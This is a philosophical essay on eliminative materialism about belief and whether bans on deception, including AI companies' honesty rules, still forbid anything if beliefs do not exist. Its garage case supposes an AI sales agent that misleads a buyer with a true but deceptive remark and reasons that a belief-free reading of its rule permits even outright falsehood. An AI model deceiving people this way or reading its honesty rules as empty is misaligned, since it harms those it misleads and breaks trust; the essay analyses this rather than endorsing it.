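# Eliminative materialism about belief and what becomes of bans on deception

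## What does a ban on deception forbid, and where does belief come into it?

Eliminative materialism, or eliminativism, is the thesis that beliefs and desires do not exist. Its defenders, most famously Paul and Patricia Churchland, hold that the everyday way of explaining people is so mistaken that a mature science of the brain will replace it. This is a minority view in the philosophy of mind, but it bears on ethics because philosophers usually define deceiving someone as causing that person to have a false belief. If nobody has beliefs, it is not obvious what a rule against deception forbids. The question is also practical, because companies that build AI systems have adopted such rules, and an advanced system might predict what people will do from a description of their brains, without using the concept of belief.

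Philosophers use the term *folk psychology* for the everyday way of explaining people's actions, such as saying that Ann took an umbrella because she believed it was raining and wanted to stay dry. Ann's belief is a *propositional attitude*, a mental state directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Hoping that it is raining is a different attitude to the same proposition. Ann's belief is false if it is not raining, so a false belief requires both a mental state and a proposition it is directed at.

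An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and states that exist according to a theory. Beliefs are in the ontology of folk psychology but not in that of chemistry. An AI agent's model of the world also has an ontology. If the agent predicts what people do from neurons and their connections alone, its ontology may not include beliefs, however good its predictions are.

### The standard definition, clause by clause

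The dictionary definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) explains why many philosophers find this too broad. It implies that a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives whoever sees it. It also implies that Steffi deceives Paul if she tells him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he thinks she means C. S. Lewis. On the narrower traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have "a false belief that is known or believed to be false" by the deceiver.

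The word "intentionally" means that Steffi does not count as having deceived anyone. Some philosophers would say she did, because they think people can deceive by accident. Others hold that deceiving is always intentional, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief whether on purpose or by accident. An intention is itself a propositional attitude, so the first word, "intentionally", already relies on folk psychology.

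The words "cause to have" mean that deceiving someone, like curing someone, requires success. A swindler whom nobody believes has only tried to deceive. Thomas Carson's version of the definition also counts it as deception when the target already has the false belief and the deceiver causes them to keep it.

Philosophers also dispute which ways of causing a false belief count as deception. Suppose Andrew intentionally makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England by operating on his brain or drugging him. Several philosophers deny that this is deception. Mahon's definition requires the target to form or keep the belief on the basis of evidence that the deceiver brought about. On this view, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that purports to prove that there are vampires and it convinces Ben, but not if he only gets Ben to read somebody else's book. That requirement seems too strict,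 because passing on a document that one knows to be wrong looks like an ordinary way to deceive.

Deception has to result in a false belief. The target need not be an adult human, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions chimpanzees, dogs and infants as possible victims. By this definition, the possible victims are exactly those that can have beliefs.

The final clause concerns what the deceiver believes. In Bas van Fraassen's example, Michael convinces Gertrude that a dangerous bridge is safe, though he has no opinion about it himself. He does not believe that he is telling her something false, but it is still natural to say that he deceives her. Carson therefore offers a weaker condition, that the deceiver does not believe the proposition to be true.

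### Commission and omission

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan published the broadest account of deception in 1977. They counted four results as deception: the target gains a false belief, keeps a false belief, loses a true belief, or fails to gain a true one. A deceiver can cause any of these (deception by commission) or merely allow it (deception by omission), which makes eight forms.

Hiding a page of the newspaper so that someone never learns of a distant earthquake is commission, and it leaves that person without a truth they would have learned. Distracting a forgetful person at the right moment, so that they lose a memory for good, is also commission. Someone who knows that a chief executive was forced out, but says nothing while a colleague reads that the reason was ill health, deceives by omission. So does a parent who doesn't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus.

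Mahon doubts that keeping someone ignorant is deception at all. A person who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from one who thinks it is Riga, because the first is ignorant and the second is mistaken. The distinction is sound, but a ban that followed it strictly would leave a large gap, since silence so often produces error as well as ignorance. Fallis argues in *Lying and omissions* that half-truths and other deceptive omissions can be as common, misleading and dangerous as outright lies.

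Chisholm and Feehan's account has the opposite problem. They also dropped the requirement of intention, so anyone who lets another person remain unaware of some truth is deceiving them. Taken literally, this means that almost everyone is always deceiving almost everyone else. A workable ban would have to restore some limit, perhaps based on what the deceiver intended or what the target was entitled to be told.

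### Lying is a different offence

On the traditional definition, a person lies by telling someone else something they believe is false, intending that person to believe it is true. Unlike deceiving, lying requires a statement and does not have to succeed. A pupil who believes he has homework but tells his parents he has none, hoping to convince them, has lied even if they don't believe him.

People can therefore lie without deceiving. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he is sure the comrade is somewhere else. By bad luck, the comrade is in the cemetery. The prisoner lied, but he gave his interrogators a true belief.

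People can also deceive without lying. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Philosophers call her answer a *palter*, a true statement made in order to mislead. Mary has deceived John if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino this week.

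Some philosophers go further and remove the audience from the definition of lying. Roy Sorensen defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe", so a denial can be a lie even when everyone present knows it is false. On such a view, a ban on lying concerns the speaker's belief and has little to do with the hearer's. Such a ban might be easier to defend against an eliminativist, who would have only one belief to dispute instead of two. But it would permit every palter, so a capable persuader could usually mislead people without breaking it.

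### The two places of belief

Under the standard definition, the deceiver believes that the proposition is false, and the target comes to believe that it is true. Philosophers have loosened the requirement on the deceiver's belief in several ways. In legal theory, Alexander and Sherwin's *Deception in Morality and Law* defines deception as "words or conduct intended to induce false beliefs in others", which covers failed attempts as well as successful ones.

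| Definition | What the deceiver must intend or believe | What must happen to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Intends the result; knows or believes that the proposition is false | Gains a false belief |
| Carson, weakened | Intends the result; does not believe the proposition | Gains a false belief |
| Mahon | Intends the result; knows or truly believes that the proposition is false | Gains or keeps a false belief because of evidence that the deceiver brought about |
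| Chisholm and Feehan | Nothing | Gains or keeps a false belief, or loses or misses a true one |
| Alexander and Sherwin | Intends the result | Nothing, but a false belief in the target is what the deceiver aims at |

The middle column can be empty, but the right-hand column mentions the target's beliefs in every row. Even where an attempt is enough to break the ban, it is an attempt to give the target a false belief, and it is odd to prohibit an intention to produce something that cannot exist.

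Researchers who study deception by AI systems have a particular reason to define it without reference to the deceiver's beliefs. Whether a language model believes anything is contested, and they want to call its behaviour deceptive without settling that first. Peter Park and colleagues, for example, define deception by the false beliefs that a system systematically induces in others, and leave open whether the system has any beliefs of its own. This is sensible, but the definition then depends entirely on the human target having beliefs, which hardly anyone in that literature thinks to question.

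A few definitions don't mention belief in either the deceiver or the deceived. David Livingstone Smith defines lying as any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or to deprive them of true information. This replaces "belief" with "information", but someone must still explain what makes the information false.

### The wording of two companies' rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, and reorganised it around five values in October 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists the third of them as "Be *honest* and *transparent*". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being "*truthful* about what the model *knows*, does and is *uncertain* about". (The italics, here and below, mark the words that presuppose someone's beliefs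 or something close to them.)

Nearly all of these words concern the model. "Knows" and "uncertain" imply that it has something like beliefs and degrees of confidence, and "truthful" and "honest" describe whether its statements match them. Only "transparent" hints at another person, who might or might not see what is going on. That person appears more fully under a separate value, human agency, which Newsroom America summarises as strengthening people's ability to "*understand*, choose and act for themselves". Understanding a situation includes having true beliefs about it.

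Anthropic's rules for its model Claude put more weight on the party who might be deceived. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or *deceptive*", and says more specifically that it should "basically never directly *lie* or actively *deceive* anyone" it interacts with. "Lie" presupposes that the model has a view about what is true, and "deceive" presupposes, on every definition in the table, that the other party can have false beliefs. The stated reason for the rule also presupposes that people have beliefs. People "need to be able to *trust* what AIs like Claude are telling us" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*), and to trust what someone says is, roughly, to believe it because they said it.

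Replacing "false belief" with the softer "false impression" would leave such rules just as dependent on folk psychology. An impression that there is a garage is also a state directed at a proposition, and, like the belief, it is false exactly when there is no garage.

### The garage case

Suppose an owner has an AI agent sell a house that has no garage. A buyer asks what the parking is like, and the agent replies that the driveway is unusually wide, which is true. In the buyer's part of town, a wide driveway always leads to a garage, so the buyer assumes this house has one and signs the contract.

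In folk terms, the buyer wanted somewhere to keep a car under cover, came to believe that the house had a garage, and signed partly for that reason. The agent foresaw this and chose the remark because of it. The remark was true, so the agent did not lie, but it did palter. On the traditional definition it also deceived the buyer, provided that its foresight and choice amount to belief and intention. Mahon's extra condition holds too, because the remark was evidence that the agent supplied. Chisholm and Feehan could add that the agent deceived by omission, because it let the buyer go on without learning that there was no garage.

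The same events have another description. Light from a screen reaches the buyer's retinas in a certain pattern. Activity spreads through the visual and language areas of the brain, and the strengths of some connections change. The next day, activity in the motor cortex moves a hand, and a signature appears on a contract. Suppose that the agent works only with this description. It has a detailed estimate *s* of the state of the buyer's brain and a list of messages *m* that it could send, and for each message it computes

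P(signature | *s*, *m*),

the probability of a signature given that brain state and that message. Say that the figure is 0.7 for the remark about the driveway and 0.4 for "there is no garage". The agent sends the remark about the driveway because 0.7 is the larger number.

Nothing in the calculation is labelled "believes that there is a garage" or "false". The calculation also contains no distinction between evidence and mere interference, since a remark and an electric shock are both inputs that change *s*. To make this agent obey the rule "never cause a false belief", an engineer would have to specify which features of *s* the rule is about.

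A realist about belief, who thinks beliefs are real inner states, will reply that the belief is a feature of *s*, described in other terms. This feature appears when the buyer reads the remark, would have been absent if the agent had admitted that there was no garage, and would lead the buyer to ask for the garage key on moving day. The eliminativist answers that no feature of the brain, however complicated, fits the folk account of belief closely enough to count as one.

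## Why do some philosophers think there are no beliefs?

The best-known argument against the existence of beliefs is in Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He argues that folk psychology is a theory about what goes on inside people, so it could be wrong, just as ancient theories of the heavens were. He gives three reasons to think it is a very poor theory. Stephen Stich later raised other doubts about belief, based on how people use the word "believes" and how artificial neural networks store information.

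### Folk psychology as a theory

People predict each other's behaviour remarkably well. Churchland thinks they do it by relying on rough laws that they seldom put into words. One of these laws is about inference:

If someone believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then, barring confusion, distraction and so on, that person believes that *q*.

The buyer in the garage case, for example, believed that the driveway was wide and that if a house has a wide driveway, it has a garage, and so came to believe that this house had one.

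Churchland compares this law to the classical gas law. A gas with pressure *P*, volume *V* and quantity *μ* has temperature *PV*/*μR*, where *R* is a constant, unless its pressure or density is very high. Physicists describe the gas by relating it to numbers, and the law depends on arithmetical relations between those numbers. Everyday descriptions of people relate them to propositions in the same way, and the law about inference depends on logical relations between those propositions. Some philosophers think nothing physical could be "about" something else in the way a belief is, but Churchland thinks this "aboutness" is only a feature of the theory's vocabulary, much like the use of numbers in physics.

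On his view, a theoretical word gets its meaning from the laws it appears in. If "belief" means a state that obeys the laws of folk psychology, and no state comes close to obeying them, then there are no beliefs. Looking inward cannot show that there are beliefs, because a person who notices a belief in themselves is already applying the theory. In the same way, people used to be certain that they could see the sphere of the stars turning overhead, because they were applying a false theory of the sky.

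Some philosophers reply that everyday talk about beliefs isn't a theory, and that people may instead predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* explains that eliminativism doesn't depend on whether such talk is a theory. It needs only the claim that the concept of belief sets requirements that nothing comes close to meeting. Cherubs, for example, aren't part of any scientific theory, but that gives us no reason to think they exist.

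### Three charges and the replies

Churchland's first complaint is that folk psychology leaves most of mental life unexplained. It barely explains why people sleep, what mental illness is, how memory finds the right item so quickly, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It has particular trouble with learning, which it treats as acquiring new beliefs. An infant must first learn how to form and store beliefs, and that earlier learning cannot itself consist of storing beliefs.

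Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, reply that nobody can tell in advance which phenomena a theory ought to cover. Critics expected early theories of optics to explain facts that belonged to the physiology of the eye, and they faulted Lavoisier's chemistry for not explaining why metals shine. Similarly, a theory of why people act as they do may not have to explain sleep or how people catch balls. Horgan and Woodward add that cognitive psychologists have built detailed theories of perception, memory and learning from concepts much like belief and desire. This answers most of the list well. It answers the point about infants less well, but that point shows only that some learning happens without beliefs, and adults could still have them.

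Churchland also argues that folk psychology has stagnated. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but they now use folk psychology only to explain human beings and the higher animals. Even there, he thinks they have hardly improved it in 25 centuries, and he says we are barely better at explaining behaviour in its terms than Sophocles was.

Horgan and Woodward doubt that folk psychology has stood still. People now appeal more readily to unconscious beliefs and motives, and are more inclined to explain an action by the situation rather than the person's character. More importantly, Horgan and Woodward point out that most people use folk psychology to explain particular actions, not to discover new laws. For thousands of years people have judged that a rock broke a pot, or that a camel died from lack of water, without improving the theory behind such judgements,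 and the judgements are often true. Lack of progress is a bad sign only in a theory that ought to have explained more, so the charge of stagnation depends heavily on the complaint that folk psychology fails to explain sleep, memory and the rest.

Churchland relies most on the argument that folk psychology is isolated, because physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience are coming together into a single account of human beings that has no place for beliefs. He compares folk psychology to alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape. He thinks folk psychology is unlikely to be reduced to neuroscience, since that would require rules matching each folk term with a neuroscientific one, so that the laws of folk psychology followed from those of neuroscience.

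Horgan and Woodward agree that folk psychology is unlikely to be reduced to neuroscience, but they don't conclude that there are no beliefs. They cite Donald Davidson's view that every particular mental event is a brain event, although no general law connects kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. If two buyers both believe that a house has a garage, each belief would be an event in that buyer's brain, but the two events might be of very different kinds. If Davidson is right, beliefs exist and affect behaviour even though nobody can reduce folk psychology to neuroscience.

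This exposes a gap in Churchland's argument, but it may also be a problem for the engineer in the garage case, who has to specify which features of a buyer's brain state *s* the rule against deception is about. If Davidson is right, there may be no specification that works for every buyer.

Churchland's 1981 conclusion was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He claimed that folk psychology was a serious candidate for elimination but admitted that a successful reduction was still possible.

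### The alchemist's defence

Many philosophers who think beliefs exist are functionalists. They define a belief by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of, as one might define a mousetrap by what it does. A functionalist can therefore say that neuroscience and folk psychology don't compete, because neuroscience describes the materials and folk psychology describes how they are organised.

Churchland answers with an analogy to alchemy. Alchemists explained the shine of metals by saying that a spirit called mercury inhabited them. An alchemist faced with modern chemistry could reply that "ensouled by mercury" is really a functional state, the disposition to reflect light, melt when heated, and so on. Chemistry could then never refute alchemy. Since the same defense would protect any bad theory, it cannot show that folk psychology is a good one.

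Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, accept that folk psychology could have been false. It is false of the Taj Mahal, for example, which has no beliefs because it does not satisfy the theory. But they hold that the theory is purely functional, and that this makes the evidence that people satisfy it especially strong.

Who is right depends on how much folk psychology requires. If it requires only that the buyer has some state that responds to the remark about the driveway and would make the buyer ask for a garage key, it is hard to see how neuroscience could show that the buyer had no such state. If folk psychology also requires the brain to store each belief separately, it could easily be wrong.

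### Three futures without beliefs

Churchland describes three ways people might come to live without the concept of belief. He admits that they are speculation, meant to weaken the idea that thought must resemble language.

**Sentences as projections.** Suppose neuroscientists find that a brain's state is best described as a set of solid shapes in four or five dimensions, with laws for how the shapes move and interact. When someone confidently says "the house has a garage", the sentence is a one-dimensional projection of one of these shapes, a little like the shadow of a solid object. It carries enough information for communication but leaves out most of the shape. In that case, nothing in the brain would obey the laws of folk psychology, although people might go on talking about beliefs out of habit.

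A ban on deception could survive this discovery fairly well. The sentence the buyer would assent to is still false, so the ban could forbid causing people to assent to false sentences. This rule would be cruder than it looked, because two buyers might assent to the same sentence while their brains were in very different states, and might then act differently.

Suppose instead that natural language uses only a small part of the brain's inborn machinery. Scientists design a new language that uses much more of it, and within two generations everyone has switched. Churchland calls the new language's strings *übersatzen*. They are neither true nor false, and nothing like logical entailment holds between them. People no longer use sentences or have beliefs, and they have "übersatzenal attitudes" instead.

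This removes "false" as well as "belief", which makes the ban much harder to repair. An engineer could not just replace "belief" with the name of the new mental state, because "never cause a false übersatzenal attitude" would forbid nothing. Definitions of lying that replace "belief" with "information" would also fail if they still required the information to be false. Churchland says that the new strings have virtues of their own, but he doesn't say what they are. A new rule might forbid causing people to have attitudes that lack those virtues, but we can't tell whether that would still be a rule against deception without knowing more about them.

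**Brains linked directly.** The two halves of the brain communicate through a cable of about 200 million nerve fibres. If each fibre can be in either of two states each second, the cable can carry at least 200 million bits a second. Churchland estimates that spoken English carries under 500 bits a second, so the cable can carry at least 400,000 times as much. People born without the cable show little or no impairment, which suggests that the two halves learn to use whatever connections they have.

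Paul Churchland imagines an implant that sends neural activity from one person's brain to another's by microwave. Hockey teams and ballet companies could then coordinate as closely as the two halves of one brain. Libraries would hold recordings of neural activity, and people would understand each other "intimately and efficiently", but without using propositions.

That last point does not follow from the figures, because an internet cable also carries far more than 500 bits a second, and much of that is text. It is also easy to imagine something like deception between linked brains. A hockey player might transmit a pattern of activity that sends a teammate to the wrong end of the rink. It is tempting to say that the player deceived the teammate, even if neither has beliefs.

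In all three futures, Churchland expects people to keep standards for good and bad thinking, but to rebuild them in the terms of neuroscience.

### Stich on what "believes" means

Churchland's charges concern how well folk psychology explains things. In "A Content Theory of Belief", a chapter of *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich (1983) instead examines what people are doing when they say what someone believes. On his account, a speaker who says "Ann believes that it is raining" means roughly that Ann is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead the speaker to say "it is raining".

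Similarity is a matter of degree and depends on what people are interested in. In 1983 the Soviet Union was more like Canada in climate and more like Cuba in politics. Stich thinks people compare beliefs in three main respects: their causes and effects, the other beliefs held alongside them, and what their words refer to.

One of his examples is Mrs T, who is gradually losing her memory. She once believed that President McKinley was assassinated. By the end of her illness she has lost so many related beliefs that it seems wrong to say she still believes it, but she didn't stop believing it at any particular moment. Now suppose she sees her husband apparently receiving electric shocks. A red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated, and a green one will stop them if he was not. She rushes to the red button. Here it is very hard to deny that she believes McKinley was assassinated,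 although her condition is the same.

Stich describes a dog, Fido, who chases a squirrel and barks at the foot of the tree it has climbed. It seems natural to say that Fido believes the squirrel is up there. But he can't distinguish squirrels from certain squirrel-like things, such as a convincing machine. Stich invents the word "furrel" for anything that Fido treats as he treats a squirrel. If Fido chases the machine, we could say that he falsely believes it is a squirrel or that he truly believes it is a furrel, and Stich finds no satisfactory way to choose between these using folk psychology. The choice affects whether the person who set the machine running could have deceived Fido, since he has made no mistake if he thinks the machine is a furrel.

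Stich concludes that a concept this dependent on context has little use in a scientific psychology. This is weaker than Churchland's conclusion, and Marras, reviewing the book, calls it subtler than the claim that folk terms fail to refer to anything. Stich says it is "up for grabs" whether they refer. A concept can be of no use to a science and still refer to something. Botanists, for example, have no use for the category of weeds, because what counts as a weed depends on what gardeners want, but weeds plainly exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore denies that Stich's position in 1983 was strictly eliminativist.

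There is also experimental evidence against part of his account. Stich thinks that people distinguish beliefs partly by factors outside the believer's head. If a Victorian Englishman and a modern American both say "Ike was a politician" but mean different men, he thinks most people would say that they have different beliefs. Hewson tested how people make such judgements and found that they favour a "narrow" account, on which what matters is inside the head. If so, the everyday concept of belief may be more useful to science than Stich thought.

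Stich's argument raises few problems for most cases of deception. The buyer in the garage case is an adult who speaks the same language as the people judging the case, and by any of Stich's comparisons they believed there was a garage. It is harder to judge what the target of a deception believes when the target differs greatly from the person judging, as small children, people with dementia, and animals do. An AI agent that worked out people's beliefs by comparing them with itself would have this difficulty with everyone.

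### Sixteen propositions in the same weights

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) give a stronger argument than Stich's earlier one. They argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then there are no beliefs. They don't claim that memory does work this way.

These philosophers start from what they call *propositional modularity*, the folk-psychological view that beliefs are separate states, each with a content and each able to cause behaviour or further beliefs on its own. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say he stayed at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler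 is lying. Either belief would have been enough, but according to folk psychology there is a fact about which one he reasoned from.

Their "Network A" has 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They gave it 16 short propositions, ten true ("dogs have fur") and six false ("fish have fleas"), each coded as a string of 16 ones and zeros. A standard training procedure then adjusted the connection strengths, called *weights*, and the *biases*, which are numbers that each hidden and output unit adds to its input. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two propositions it had not been trained on, "cats have legs" and "cats have scales".

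The network has clearly stored the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only that. Each answer depends on many weights, each of which also contributes to many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. They argue that if Clouseau's memory is like this, it makes no sense to ask whether he used his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train.

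Likewise, suppose the low price alone might have been enough to make the buyer sign. According to folk psychology, there is still a fact about whether the buyer's belief in a garage played a part. If the buyer's brain stores everything together, perhaps there is no such fact. The remark about the driveway would still have made the buyer more likely to sign.

Critics suggested several places in the network where beliefs might be. One is the characteristic pattern of activity in Network A's four hidden units when it receives "dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues answer that this pattern disappears when the input changes, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they aren't thinking about it. Another suggestion is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that these dispositions all rest on the same weights, so one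 cannot be at work while another is idle, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

A third suggestion is that the network does store propositions separately, in a code nobody has noticed. They concede that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel argued in 1994 that a sufficiently sophisticated analysis can identify which stored information is causally active.

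Other critics doubted that anyone could learn much about human memory from such small networks. Some predicted that no one could train a network on a few thousand propositions. Large language models, which are also trained networks, have since proved them wrong. But the models' success does not show that human memory works the same way, or that the models' weights contain no separable beliefs.

Daniel Dennett and John Heil object to the other half of the conditional. They think folk psychology is much less committed to separate inner states than propositional modularity is. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, likewise defends a reading of folk psychology that networks of this kind do not threaten. The same disagreement divides Churchland from the functionalists. The Clouseau example is persuasive because people do ask which of two beliefs someone acted on, and expect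 an answer. But if there sometimes turned out to be no answer, most people would probably conclude that they had been wrong about how beliefs work, and would still think that Clouseau had beliefs.

### Does eliminativism refute itself?

Many philosophers have thought that eliminativism defeats itself. They argue that anyone who sincerely asserts something must believe it, so an eliminativist who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs must have at least one. The simplest version of the argument covers all assertions, which is wrong even by everyday standards, since liars assert things they don't believe.

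Churchland considers a version of the self-refutation objection that concerns meaning. According to this objection, a statement is only a string of noises unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminativism is true, there are no beliefs or intentions, so the statement of eliminativism is meaningless and therefore not true. Churchland replies that this assumes a theory of meaning based on folk psychology, which eliminativists reject. They could equally well conclude that the theory of meaning is mistaken.

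He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that living things differed from dead ones by containing a substance called vital spirit. A defender of this view might have argued that anyone who denies vital spirit refutes themselves, because if they are right, they have none, so they must be dead and their words are meaningless. The defender's mistake is to assume that life requires vital spirit, which is the point in dispute.

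The parallel answers the objection, but it also shows a weakness in eliminativism. Biologists eventually explained life without vital spirit, whereas eliminativists have not yet explained sincere assertion without belief, so they are asking others to accept that an explanation will come.

Paul Boghossian has a more difficult objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He argues that reasons for denying that beliefs have content are equally good reasons for denying that sentences have content. But a sentence with no content cannot be true or false, so the eliminativist can no longer say that folk psychology is false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that eliminativists can reject the assumption that a sentence's meaning lies in the conditions under which it is true. They would then need a different theory of meaning. Devitt and Rey think this makes eliminativism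 implausible, but not incoherent.

Boghossian's objection matters more for a ban on deception than the simpler objections do. Eliminativists who accept that sentences can be true or false can still say that the agent misled the buyer into assenting to a false one. But those who give up truth and falsity too, as the story about *übersatzen* suggests they might, need another way to explain what was wrong with the buyer's state.

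### Who holds the view now

Few philosophers defend full eliminativism about belief. Patricia Churchland's *Neurophilosophy* (1986) argued for eliminativism from neuroscience, but she has also pointed out that scientists often keep part of a faulty theory and rework the rest. This moderate position, called revisionary materialism, allows that something recognisably like belief may survive.

Other philosophers have attacked the broader idea that the brain represents the world at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Ramsey went further in 2007 than he and his colleagues had in 1990, arguing that networks like theirs contain no inner representations of any kind. Anthony Chemero treats a person and their surroundings as a single physical system and explains behaviour without representations. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin also reject representations, but mainly for basic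 kinds of cognition, which probably don't include reading a message about a driveway. Defenders of representation reply that tasks such as planning will be hard to explain without it.

Illusionists, including Keith Frankish, are eliminativists about the special felt qualities that introspection seems to reveal in experience. This does not commit them to denying beliefs, and their explanation of why experiences seem to have these qualities depends on the idea that people misrepresent their own inner states.

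Stich changed his mind in the 1990s. He came to think there is no principled way to decide when a theory is so mistaken that its words refer to nothing, so neither "there are beliefs" nor "there are no beliefs" has clear support.

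## If there are no beliefs, does the ban forbid nothing?

If eliminativists are right that there are no beliefs, a rule against causing false beliefs forbids nothing, because there are no false beliefs to cause. A rule that requires true beliefs would be impossible to obey.

A little logical notation shows why. Let *a* be an action, and write B(*x*) for "*x* is a belief", F(*x*) for "*x* is false", T(*x*) for "*x* is true", C(*a*, *x*) for "*a* causes the target to have *x*", and H(*a*, *x*) for "the target has *x* after *a*". "Never cause a false belief" then requires every action *a* to satisfy

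∀*x* [(B(*x*) ∧ F(*x*)) → ¬C(*a*, *x*)].

In words: for every *x*, if *x* is a belief and is false, then *a* does not cause the target to have it. "Make sure the person believes the truth", applied to a particular question, requires

∃*x* [B(*x*) ∧ T(*x*) ∧ H(*a*, *x*)].

In words: there is some *x* that is a belief about the question, is true, and is in the target's possession after *a*.

Eliminativists hold that nothing is a belief (∀*x* ¬B(*x*)). If they are right, the "if" part of the ban is false of everything. In standard logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so every action obeys the ban. The duty can be met only if at least one belief exists, so every action breaches it.

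In the garage case, suppose the agent could also say outright that there is a garage, and estimated a 0.8 probability of getting a signature if it did.

| Message | Probability of signature | If beliefs exist | If nothing is a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a garage" | 0.8 | Breaks the ban, fails the duty | Obeys the ban, fails the duty |
| "The driveway is unusually wide" | 0.7 | Breaks the ban, fails the duty | Obeys the ban, fails the duty |
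| "There is no garage" | 0.4 | Obeys the ban, meets the duty | Obeys the ban, fails the duty |

In the last column all three messages get the same result, so neither rule gives the agent any reason to prefer the honest one. Small changes of wording also start to matter a great deal, because two instructions that a human estate agent would treat as nearly the same now have opposite effects. "Send any message that does not cause a false belief" would let the agent send the outright falsehood, while "Send only messages that leave the buyer with a true belief" would stop it from sending anything.

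All of this depends on the premise that there are no beliefs. Churchland argued that folk psychology is a bad theory, but a theory can be bad even if the things it describes exist.

### Light and demons

When people give up a theory, they sometimes keep believing in the things it described and sometimes conclude that those things don't exist. Steven Savitt distinguished these two kinds of change in 1974, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with light and demons. Physicists came to identify light with electromagnetic radiation and revised much of what people had thought about it, but they never concluded that light did not exist. Savitt calls this kind of change ontologically conservative. The change was ontologically radical in the case of demons, which people once used to explain bizarre behaviour. Nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome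 resembles a malevolent spirit, so people concluded that there were no demons.

What a rule forbids depends on whether its words refer to anything. A librarian's rule to keep manuscripts out of the light forbids much the same things as it did before Maxwell explained light as an electromagnetic wave. But a rule against making pacts with demons now forbids nothing, because there are no demons, although someone can still try to make such a pact.

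Eliminativists expect that beliefs, like demons, will turn out not to exist. To establish this, they need an account of how wrong a theory can be before its words stop referring to anything. Showing that folk psychology contains serious errors is not enough, since the ancient Greeks were badly wrong about lightning, and lightning still exists.

### Near enough to count as a belief

The best-known account of this kind comes from David Lewis. His *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) starts with a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17, X later met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The detective never explains who X, Y and Z are, but the guests can work out that they are whichever three people did these things. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did them, X is Plum, Y is Peacock and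 Z is Mustard. If no three people did anything of the sort, the names refer to nobody.

Now suppose the detective made one small mistake, and Peacock actually went to the attic at 11:37. The story is then strictly true of no one, but it would be silly to conclude that Y does not exist. Lewis says the names refer to whoever comes nearest to fitting the story, provided they come near enough and nobody else comes equally near.

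He applies the same method to the mind. One collects the platitudes that everybody knows about mental states, what causes them and what they cause. For belief, the list might include these:

1. People who hear something from a source they trust usually come to believe it.
2. People who believe that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, usually come to believe that *q*.
3. People who want something, and believe that an action will get it for them, tend to perform that action.
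4. When someone acts, there is a fact about which of their beliefs they acted on.

Lewis requires only that most of the platitudes hold, so a term can still refer to something when a few of them are false. If "most" means at least three of these four, "belief" refers to something as long as people have states that satisfy three of them. Suppose human memory works like the small network that Ramsey and colleagues trained, which stores everything in the same weights. The fourth platitude would then be false, but the other three could still be true, in which case there would be beliefs.

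In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis divides a theory that introduces new words into a claim that something does what the theory describes, "or near enough", and a decision to name that thing. Eliminativists dispute the claim in the case of belief. If they are right, the word "belief" is still meaningful. Lewis compares such words to "the moon of Venus", which refers to nothing, although everyone knows what it would refer to if Venus had a moon. Likewise, a ban on deception would be intelligible in a world without beliefs, but it would forbid nothing there.

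Lewis admits in *Reduction of Mind* that it is vague how closely states must fit the platitudes to count as beliefs. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston used the name "dephlogisticated air" for what we call oxygen. Lewis thinks there is no fact about whether their phrase referred to oxygen or to nothing. But he thinks folk psychology is far closer to the truth than phlogiston theory. People are physically capable of much bizarre behaviour, but folk psychology correctly predicts that they will seldom engage in it. This is good evidence that people have states that roughly fit the first three platitudes. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, because a person could predict behaviour well while being wrong about how the brain stores information.

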